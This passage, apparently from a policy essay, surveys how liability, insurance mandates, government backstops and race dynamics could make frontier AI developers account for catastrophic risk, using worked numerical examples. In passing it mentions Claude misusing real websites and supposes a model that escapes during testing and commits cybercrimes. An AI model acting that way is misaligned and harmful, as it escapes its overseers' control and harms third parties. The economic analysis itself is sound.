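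A government could instead offer a discount to companies that report their own near misses. That would encourage reporting, but it would also reduce what a company pays for the risk it took. Anthropic chose to publish its account of Claude misusing real websites. Under Hanson's formula with the same numbers, an incident that caused almost no harm but involved two danger signs would cost about $9 million. A company that had to pay that much for each incident might look less hard for others.

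### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when an AI company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

Suppose five equally risky developers can each pay up to $200 billion, and one causes $600 billion of damage. It pays $200 billion and goes bankrupt, and the other four pay the remaining $400 billion, or $100 billion each. Without the scheme, the victims would have borne that $400 billion loss. If such an accident has a 1% chance of happening, each rival expects to lose $1 billion, which gives it a reason to check what that developer is doing.

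Friedman hopes that developers would respond by agreeing on safety practices, auditing one another and sharing tools for controlling AI. Rivals often understand a dangerous model better than a regulator does. But they face the same difficulty as the fifty households that wanted to pay a factory to make less smoke. Suppose removing the risk would cost $2 billion and the four rivals would gain $4 billion together. None would gain enough to pay for it alone. Four companies can reach a deal far more easily than fifty households, though they would have to let competitors see their secrets. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting this cooperation from antitrust law.

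He would set each company's share by its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are much the same measures that make poor tax bases, so a developer that made its model safer without shrinking it or earning less from it would still pay the same share of the cost of its rivals' accidents.

Sharing the cost could also make a company less careful. To prevent this, Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds, so that it never saves money by passing on the cost. He then questions this rule, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful owner buy its technology. He considers alternatives, including a fixed dollar threshold and treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay.

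With five developers, the scheme would raise the limit on damages from $200 billion to $1 trillion. That would easily cover a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, but not a pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A catastrophe could also reduce the value of every AI company at once. If each rival could then pay only $50 billion, the victims of the $600 billion accident would be $200 billion short. Friedman also acknowledges that his scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find the first company liable.

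### Research that liability does not reward

Weil mentions that his proposal could also fail because the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes. A 2026 article in *The Economic Journal* by Chen and Hua supports this concern. They model AI products that can harm third parties and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can raise welfare by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and general safety research. But when research can target the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulations that limit the risk directly can do better.

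An example with invented numbers shows why the kind of research matters. Suppose a company's products cause $20 million of ordinary accidents a year and carry an extreme risk with an expected cost of $80 million a year, which no court could collect. To make the company pay for both, courts charge it five times the harm from each ordinary accident, or $100 million a year in total.

| What the research does | Yearly benefit to society | Yearly saving to the company |
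|---|---|---|
| Cuts both risks by 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cuts only ordinary accidents by 10% | $2 million | $10 million |
| Cuts only the extreme risk by 50% | $40 million | $0 |

The company has the right incentive only when the same research reduces both ordinary accidents and the extreme risk. It would spend $9 million to prevent $2 million of ordinary accidents, but nothing on research that would halve only the extreme risk. Raising the multiple to ten would double the reward for preventing ordinary accidents but leave the reward for the most valuable research at zero.

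How much this limit on liability matters depends on whether the safety research that prevents ordinary accidents also prevents catastrophes. Better monitoring of AI agents, for instance, might catch both a costly mistake and the start of a much larger harm. Work on stopping a model from helping to design a virus may prevent few everyday accidents. A regulator could require that work directly, or forbid the release of models that fail a test of whether they refuse to help.

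### A bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill for American states. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of frontier models strictly liable when a model causes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, in one event or over 12 months
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, counted the same way
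- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers developers that have done a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure that each state could change. Every such developer that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, including one that trained the original version. Companies that only use or resell the model would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer couldn't shift it onto them by contract. A developer also couldn't use as a defence that the AI had acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

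Victims would no longer have to prove fault, and joint liability would give them a better chance of finding a defendant who can pay. A parent company that manages the model's development would also be liable, so it couldn't protect itself by leaving the dangerous work to a subsidiary with little money. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer with $400 million would still have only that much to pay claims. The new rule also applies only when the harm reaches a very high threshold, so it doesn't cover near misses, although victims could still sue under existing law.

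The computing threshold creates another gap, because the bill doesn't cover a company that has never exceeded it, however dangerous its models are. Once a company has exceeded the threshold, the bill also covers its smaller models if they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Friedman warns that fixed thresholds may become outdated as smaller models become dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute argues that developers of frontier AI should face strict liability because reasonable care can't remove the danger, as with activities that courts already treat as abnormally dangerous. Weil adds that negligence law requires developers to follow only well-established safety practices, so it gives them no reason to invent better ones. Strict liability gives them a reason, because they save money whenever they reduce the harm.

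Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, give outsiders $500 million of benefits that they don't pay for, and do $200 million of expected harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Releasing it would be worth $400 million to society. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $100 million, so it would keep the model off the market. Under negligence it wouldn't have to pay if it took reasonable precautions, so it would release the model. But if the outsiders' benefit were only $50 million, negligence would allow a release that cost society $50 million, and strict liability would prevent it.

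Weil argues that governments should pay for such benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes. A subsidy of a little over $100 million would get the first model released without excusing the second developer from paying for the harm it causes. Subsidies are the cleaner solution in principle, but the government would have to know which models deserved them, and a developer facing a lawsuit can't count on receiving one.

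Ball objects more broadly that American innovation has flourished largely where liability is limited, and that expanding liability to software could stop much of that innovation. For business uses of AI, he suggests that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between the developer and the customer. In return, developers would be shielded from ordinary lawsuits. The contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the third parties would have no say in the price. Ball says that his system would probably not cover catastrophes by itself.

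His objection is also weaker against a narrow bill than against strict liability for everything. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, existing law would still govern harm from a chatbot that gives one user bad tax advice. The new liability would still affect the development of capable models, because any of them might cause a catastrophe and developers would factor in the expected cost of that liability from the start.

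### Whether liability can replace regulation

Weil's essay replies to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until lawmakers passed meaningful regulation. Weil thinks liability should be the main tool and regulation should fill its gaps. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a regulator can't prescribe the steps. Developers are better placed to find them, and liability gives them a reason to look. Under his approach, a company that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should want to wait six months for better safety tools, even if no rule required it to.

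Ramakrishnan replies in his 2026 article that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it punishes developers for finding and revealing danger. He thinks no change in the liability rules can fully correct that. He concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts urgently need the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

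Ball, who is much more worried than either of them about the cost of lawsuits, also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes. He reads the evidence as showing that managers tend not to think about extreme risks when the possible losses are so large. Even a company that could pay any damages would take too little care if its managers never thought about being sued.

Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer in practice than this suggests. Weil would have legislatures write the liability rules in advance, since courts may move too slowly. He accepts that frontier models may need some direct rules and government help against hacking by foreign states. He recognises that liability in one country can't deal with developers in another unless governments agree to enforce each other's judgments. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law to suit AI.

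Weil and Ramakrishnan still disagree about who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter a developer that is too optimistic to expect one, so Weil would require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to set aside enough money, couldn't release the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. Developers would need a form of approval before release, and insurers or investors would do much of the judging that Ramakrishnan would give to a public body or neutral experts.

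## Insurance as a check on developers

Weil's insurance requirement would affect a developer much as compulsory insurance affected the factory owner with the dangerous boiler. The developer would have to pay a premium this year against a remote loss that it could never pay for itself, and it could lower that premium by taking precautions.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. Suppose also that its insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

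| | No insurance | Full cover required |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to the developer without the precaution | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected yearly cost with the precaution | $5 million | $100 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $5 million | $100 million |
| Does the developer pay $50 million for it? | No | Yes |

The mandate can also determine whether the developer stays in business. If it earns $180 million a year before these costs, it can stay open only by taking the precaution, because the precaution and the lower premium together cost $150 million, while the premium without the precaution is $200 million. If it earns only $120 million, it can't afford either option and has to close.

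All of this depends on the insurer being able to observe the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays at $200 million and the developer saves nothing by being careful. The developer then has less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which has its own $1 billion at stake. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting policyholders, making them pay the first part of any loss, and refusing to cover those who skip basic precautions.

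### What happened to Texas oil drillers

According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state administrative data to compare how small and large firms responded.

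Small firms substantially improved their environmental results and produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests it may have been doing more harm than good. This roughly fits the example, in which some firms take more care and others shrink or leave.

The study is good evidence that an insurance mandate can work on companies too small to pay for the damage they do. But insurers could look up a driller's past spills, and they have no comparable record for a frontier model, which could also do much more damage than a leaking well.

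Other research on pollution is mixed. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance seems to reduce rare, large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, it has sometimes made firms less careful or helped only a little. The article also criticizes compensation funds such as America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which charges oil companies a flat rate per barrel however careful they are.

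### What an insurer could change at a frontier developer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm. Companies must be taking too little care for a reason an insurer could correct, and the insurer must gain by correcting it. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but didn't fund the research.

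On the first condition, Trout sees little need for insurers to police accidents that hurt customers. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its developer already wants to fix it. He sees much more potential for insurers to help prevent rare disasters that hurt strangers, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay damages is a minor problem at the largest developers. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so they could pay that much themselves, though smaller startups could go bankrupt. Trout thinks other causes of carelessness matter more: the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy for free, and overoptimistic founders.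 An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would have to consider rare disasters every year, even if a founder preferred not to.

This part of the argument rests more on judgement than on data. Trout asks readers whether they think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and expects them to answer no. It is also unclear how much a premium would influence the richest companies. At a 10% premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in over $100 billion. If insurance were mandatory, an insurer would have more influence over such a company by refusing to cover it until it met certain conditions.

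The second condition is that preventing accidents is the insurer's best way to save money. Insurers can also save money by helping policyholders escape blame. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Strict liability makes this harder.

Competition between insurers can also discourage prevention. If one insurer pays for safety research, its rivals can use the results and undercut its prices. Trout would therefore like a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual (owned by its policyholders). But under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer normal practice to stay lax, because courts often judge care against it.

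The design of the mandate matters a great deal. Trout compares one that he expects to achieve little with one that he would support:

| | Weak mandate | Preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
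| Can the policy exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer use a subsidiary that insures only its parent? | Yes | No |

Trout doubts that insurers would offer the second kind of policy voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to sell several hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the insured amount, and supply to run out somewhere above $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. Without a mutual or a pool, an insurance mandate could stop frontier development altogether, which Trout regards as a failure of the mandate.

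### Why insurers hold back

For a disaster with a 1% chance of happening, a price of 6% to 10% of the coverage is six to ten times the expected loss. The price is this high partly because an insurer that promises $20 billion must have access to that much capital. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting the whole sum at risk, the insurer would pay them $1.6 billion a year, compared with an expected loss of $200 million.

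Insurers normally avoid this by using the same capital to back many unrelated policies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

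The second case is closer to the AI market. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. They also doubt that past claims will help much in setting prices, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has collected three years of data, its customers are using very different systems.

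Insurers have priced some rare disasters without much data. A 1981 study used nuclear premiums to infer that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later review of real accidents showed that the insurers were closer. This may be partly luck, because scarce capital also raises premiums, which can make insurers seem to expect more accidents than they do.

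Insurers handled terrorism much worse. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Frontier AI probably involves both dangers that insurers recognise but can't measure and dangers that nobody has thought of. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with the first kind and badly with the second.

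Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. AIG and Great American have asked permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

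Developers have trouble buying cover too. EconoFact recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. Policies written specifically for AI exist, but they pay at most about $50 million.

The exclusions are a sensible reaction to a risk that insurers had been covering by accident. In March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was still in policies that didn't mention AI. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect AI systems or reward companies for making them safer.

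### Splitting the loss into layers

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if they pooled data and agreed on standards. For catastrophes caused by frontier models, they propose that ordinary insurers pay first and that an industry mutual, through which frontier developers would insure one another, pay for larger losses. Investors would take some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, and the government would pay for losses beyond what the private market could bear.

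A mutual insurer gives developers a reason to watch one another, as does Friedman's plan for rivals to share unpaid damages. Unlike in Friedman's plan, members of a mutual pay in advance and can set conditions for joining. American nuclear operators already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping the industry regulate itself.

A catastrophe bond pays investors high interest in return for the risk of losing their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes the bonds as a way to reach hedge funds and other investors with far more money than insurers have. The bonds are expensive because the full amount must be held in a trust from the start, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors also know much less than developers do about how dangerous a model is. A bond that paid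 out when a developer "lost control" of a model would lead to years of argument over whether that had happened, whereas everyone can agree on the strength of an earthquake.

The closest working example is American nuclear power. Utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to sell it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators had to insure, and the government agreed to stand behind losses too large for the private market. Today insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident and the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion. With those limits, the loss would divide like this:

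| Size of the accident | Insurers | Nuclear industry | Left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

Frontier developers could afford something similar, since five of them could fund a $13 billion layer for $2.6 billion each. Copying the inspections would be harder. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers who visit each plant, and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, but a developer may replace its main model several times between annual inspections. Even with decades of experience, the nuclear pool has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, adjusted for inflation.

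### What a government backstop does to incentives

A government backstop brings private insurers into a market they would otherwise avoid, but it can weaken developers' incentive to take care. Suppose an AI accident has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. Private insurers pay the first $20 billion, and the government pays the other $80 billion without charging for that coverage. A safety measure that cut the damage to $50 billion would save society an average of $500 million a year. But private insurers would still owe $20 billion after an accident, so they would have no reason to lower the premium for a developer that adopted the measure.

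The government could fix this by charging for its share. It would charge $800 million a year without the safety measure and $300 million with it, so the developer would save the full $500 million. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit. They call the federal terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

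Refusing to offer a government backstop would not necessarily solve the problem, because developers and insurers already have a free one if people expect the government to step in after a disaster. An agreement made in advance at least lets the government demand premiums and security measures in return. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises the more basic objection that spending public money to protect private companies from their own risks is hard to justify when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or renewable energy.

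A government that charges for its layer also has to estimate the risk, just as it would to set a tax on expected harm.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has proposed a cheap way to improve these estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts can't assign probabilities to AI catastrophes until they have a reasonably complete list of what could go wrong, and that people tend to imagine only what has happened before. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests building that list through an exercise the US Treasury already runs for terrorism.

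Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate the total loss and how much of it they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant markets have to take part, and at least 90% respond. The estimated losses from one past scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

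An AI version could reveal a lot about the size of possible losses. For example, it might show that hundreds of insurers would face claims if one model provider failed, which none of them could see from its own records. Describing a disaster in detail also prompts people to think of ways to prevent it. And if Trout is right that insurers do worst with dangers they have never considered, just showing them a scenario should help.

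But the exercise estimates only what a disaster would cost, and a premium also depends on how likely the disaster is. For a $240 billion loss, the expected cost is $240 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes and calm exaggerated fears. That seems doubtful if insurers have to take the scenario as given. The Treasury would need to ask for probabilities as well, but insurers have no special knowledge of how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

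As more policies exclude AI, more insurers could truthfully tell the Treasury that a terrible AI disaster would cost them very little. The Treasury would therefore have to ask about total damage, insured or not. Insurers would also be less careful with an estimate if they never had to sell cover based on it.

### Losses that no one could pay

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. At $10 million a life, the earlier example of a model with a 0.1% chance of killing 340 million people had an expected cost of $3.4 trillion, so even a fair premium for that one release would be about three times the industry's spare capital. If the deaths occurred, the loss would be $3,400 trillion.

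Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction. He argues that insuring smaller catastrophes should still reduce the risk of the largest ones, to the extent that they have the same causes. Better security against model theft, for example, might well reduce both risks. But an insurer would have no reason to pay for a precaution that only prevented extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim for extinction.

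Adding layers of coverage doesn't remove the limit on how much insurance can pay. AI companies fund a mutual, investors fund a bond and taxpayers fund a backstop, but a large enough disaster would ruin all of them together. The government could still charge developers a premium for a risk of that size, but the premium would be a tax, since nobody could pay the claims.

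## Competition between developers and between countries

Taxes, liability and insurance are meant to make a developer account for harm it would otherwise ignore, but they may not be enough if the developer has a rival. If it holds back while the rival releases a dangerous model, it loses the market and still bears the risk from the rival's model. Even a developer that fully accounts for its own losses from a catastrophe can therefore release a model it considers too dangerous.

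### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, which could be companies or countries, racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, makes an investment of I. With probability π, the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each player D, whoever caused it. If the other player, the follower, gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

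leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better whenever

V > I / π

Suppose the investment is $100 billion, the chance of success is 80%, and the catastrophe costs each player $1 trillion. If the prize is $200 billion, the leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower expects to lose $200 billion. Each player would therefore rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival deploy.

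| Who decides | Formula | Lowest prize that justifies deployment | The same if the catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player who expects the rival to deploy | I / π | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A player with no rival | [I + (1 − π)D] / π | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Someone deciding for both players | [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though the leader expects to lose. A worse catastrophe widens this region but doesn't make anyone wait. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

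The race also loses a chance to make the system safer. In the model, more research time raises the chance of success, with diminishing returns. If some amount of research gives an 80% chance, doubling it gives 96%. That would lower the prize needed to justify deployment for both players together from 6.25 to about 1.9.

A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. By deploying first, it expects to reduce its own loss from catastrophe by 1, which covers its full investment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse the potential catastrophe, the stronger this incentive becomes. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, and Tan cites statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk as examples of this reasoning.

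"Society" in this model consists only of the two racers. If a catastrophe also cost everyone else 80, and they got none of the benefits of deployment, deployment would have to be worth 26.25 to justify the risk. The gap between what racers do and what society wants could therefore be much wider than the model's gap between 1.25 and 6.25.

### Raising the cost of winning or sharing the prize

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. Suppose a regulator makes any player deposit 20 before deploying and keeps the money if the system turns out to be unsafe. With a 20% chance of failure, the deposit adds 4 to the leader's expected costs, and the threshold becomes (1 + 4) / 0.8 = 6.25. The deposit should equal twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, so that the leader is charged for both players' losses.

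The deposit is more than three times the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe and expects the scheme to work best for severe disasters that people survive. A smaller deposit would still help. A deposit of 5, for example, would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5.

In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system fails. But in his description of the policy, a developer forfeits its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system fails. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 4 would deter uncertified deployment as much as a deposit of 20 does in the formula. Developers could afford the smaller deposit far more easily, and the regulator could collect it before any catastrophe. But a certified developer would keep its deposit even if its system failed, so the scheme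 would depend on how reliably certification identified unsafe systems.

Prize-sharing works by making it less costly to come second. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, the threshold becomes

I / [π(1 − 2S)]

With a share of 40%, the threshold is again 6.25. At that prize, both players have an expected payoff of zero, so neither has a reason to rush. With an equal split, neither would want to pay for the investment just to be first. A regulator could also reach 6.25 by combining the two policies, with a deposit of 10 (under the formula) and a 20% share.

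Developers could adopt a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Courts could enforce such a promise between two companies in one country. Between countries, the promise would be much less believable if, as Tan assumes, the winner gains complete military and economic dominance, because it could then refuse to pay.

### Whether restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. Their model has two countries, each of which chooses a careful or an accelerated path. One of them will certainly develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost of c from the added danger. Two countries on the same path have equal chances of winning, but a careful country has only a chance x of beating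 an accelerating one. Restraint is stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Since coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, the gain is 25% of 80, or 20.

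| Cost of the added danger | Both careful | Accelerating alone | Careful while the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the danger lowers payoffs by 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful. When the danger lowers payoffs by 30, a country should be careful if it expects the other to be. If it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it would get 30 instead of 10.

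Game theorists call the second situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly describe competition for superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is the better strategy if each side can trust the other.

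Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly because they model different moments. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two careful countries still get AGI and avoid the added danger. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and a player who waits should expect the rival to deploy. His formula therefore compares leading with following, but not with an outcome in which neither deploys.

Adding that outcome to Tan's example brings the two models much closer. If neither player ever deployed, both would get zero. At a prize of 2, zero is better than the leader's expected loss of 1.4, so a player who was sure that the rival would wait should wait too. The whole "suicide region" is then a stag hunt, and reassurance could stop the race. At prizes between 3.75 and 6.25, a player gains by deploying even if the rival would have waited, so reassurance isn't enough, and only a penalty or a shared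 prize would change that incentive.

Several facts would help to decide which model fits:

- **Would the rival stop if it were sure that its opponent had stopped?** If not, Tan's result holds. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. That is encouraging, but countries can agree about a danger and still race.
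- **Does careful development remove much of the danger?** If careful AGI is nearly as dangerous as rushed AGI, the added danger from accelerating is small and countries will race.
- **How much does the loser get?** CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) suggests that AI could become a commodity with many suppliers, which would leave plenty for whoever came second. An AGI that rapidly improved itself might leave nothing.
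- **How close is AGI?** Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race with many rounds, in which both countries earn smaller returns until AGI arrives. When the danger costs 10, accelerating alone gains a country 10 at the finish. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint lasts as long as careful AI earns at least 1.1 more a year than rushed AI in the meantime. If the chance is 50%, careful AI has to earn 10 more.

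Restraint is therefore hardest when the danger is greatest. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring rivals' progress. Early in the race, a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to wait. Near the end, a competitor that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unfinished system.

The two views also lead to different predictions about the effect of a smaller disaster that serves as a warning. Tan expects such a disaster to change little unless governments respond by imposing liability or prize-sharing, because the estimated harm from a catastrophe cancels out, however large it is. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could make global coordination possible. A visible disaster could help in a stag hunt, because each side would know that the other had also seen it.

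### Two companies in an ordinary market

Companies can race to release products too early even when coming second still has value and nobody is close to AGI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or spend a period testing it first. If a released product proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it but must pay for its share of the harm already done.

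Suppose a safe product earns $100 million a year for whoever sells it, and two firms have such similar technology that either both products are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 55%. A year of testing would reveal the truth, while releasing an unsafe product would cost $100 million in liability, split between the firms if both released it. A firm that releases alone keeps 90% of the market in the second year. Each firm's expected profit over two years is:

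| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $22.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Firm releases now | $30.5 million | $17.5 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested products. Each then expects to earn $17.5 million, when it could have expected $22.5 million if both had waited.

Better liability rules do not necessarily solve this. Choi and colleagues show that two firms acting together will make the choice that is best for society if they pay the same fraction of the harm as they receive of the benefits. If a safe product is worth another $100 million a year to customers, the firms receive half of the benefits and should pay half of the harm. In the example, that would make the total harm $200 million. Society would gain $90 million on average if both firms tested first and $70 million if both released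 now. With this liability, two firms acting together would test first, but because the firms compete, both release now.

Raising the liability to about $150 million would make testing the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival did. With liability between about $115 million and $147 million, a firm would release early only if it expected its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

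Competition can also make firms release products too slowly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the firms' products are unsafe, tests miss 30% of unsafe products, and being first brings no lasting advantage. A firm that waits while its rival releases learns whether the products are safe and expects $20 million. If both release now, each expects $10 million. Both therefore wait for the other to go first, and because their tests are unreliable, each expects only $4.7 million. If the harm to society is large enough, though, waiting is still better for society.

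Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for example through public support for open-weight models. Open release may suit products whose harm is limited and reversible. But if an open-weight model could help someone make a weapon, nobody could withdraw it after release, whereas a developer could withdraw a closed model that it had rushed out. Choi and colleagues also accept that governments may have few ways to change these features of the market and may need to regulate risky releases directly.

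### What one country's rule can do

A regulator can stop a race between two companies in its own country by requiring both to test their systems. It has less power over companies abroad, and some companies at home can leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists problems that countries struggle to solve alone, such as harm that crosses borders and firms that relocate to avoid strict rules. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Lian and Schaab (2026) study how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate AI.

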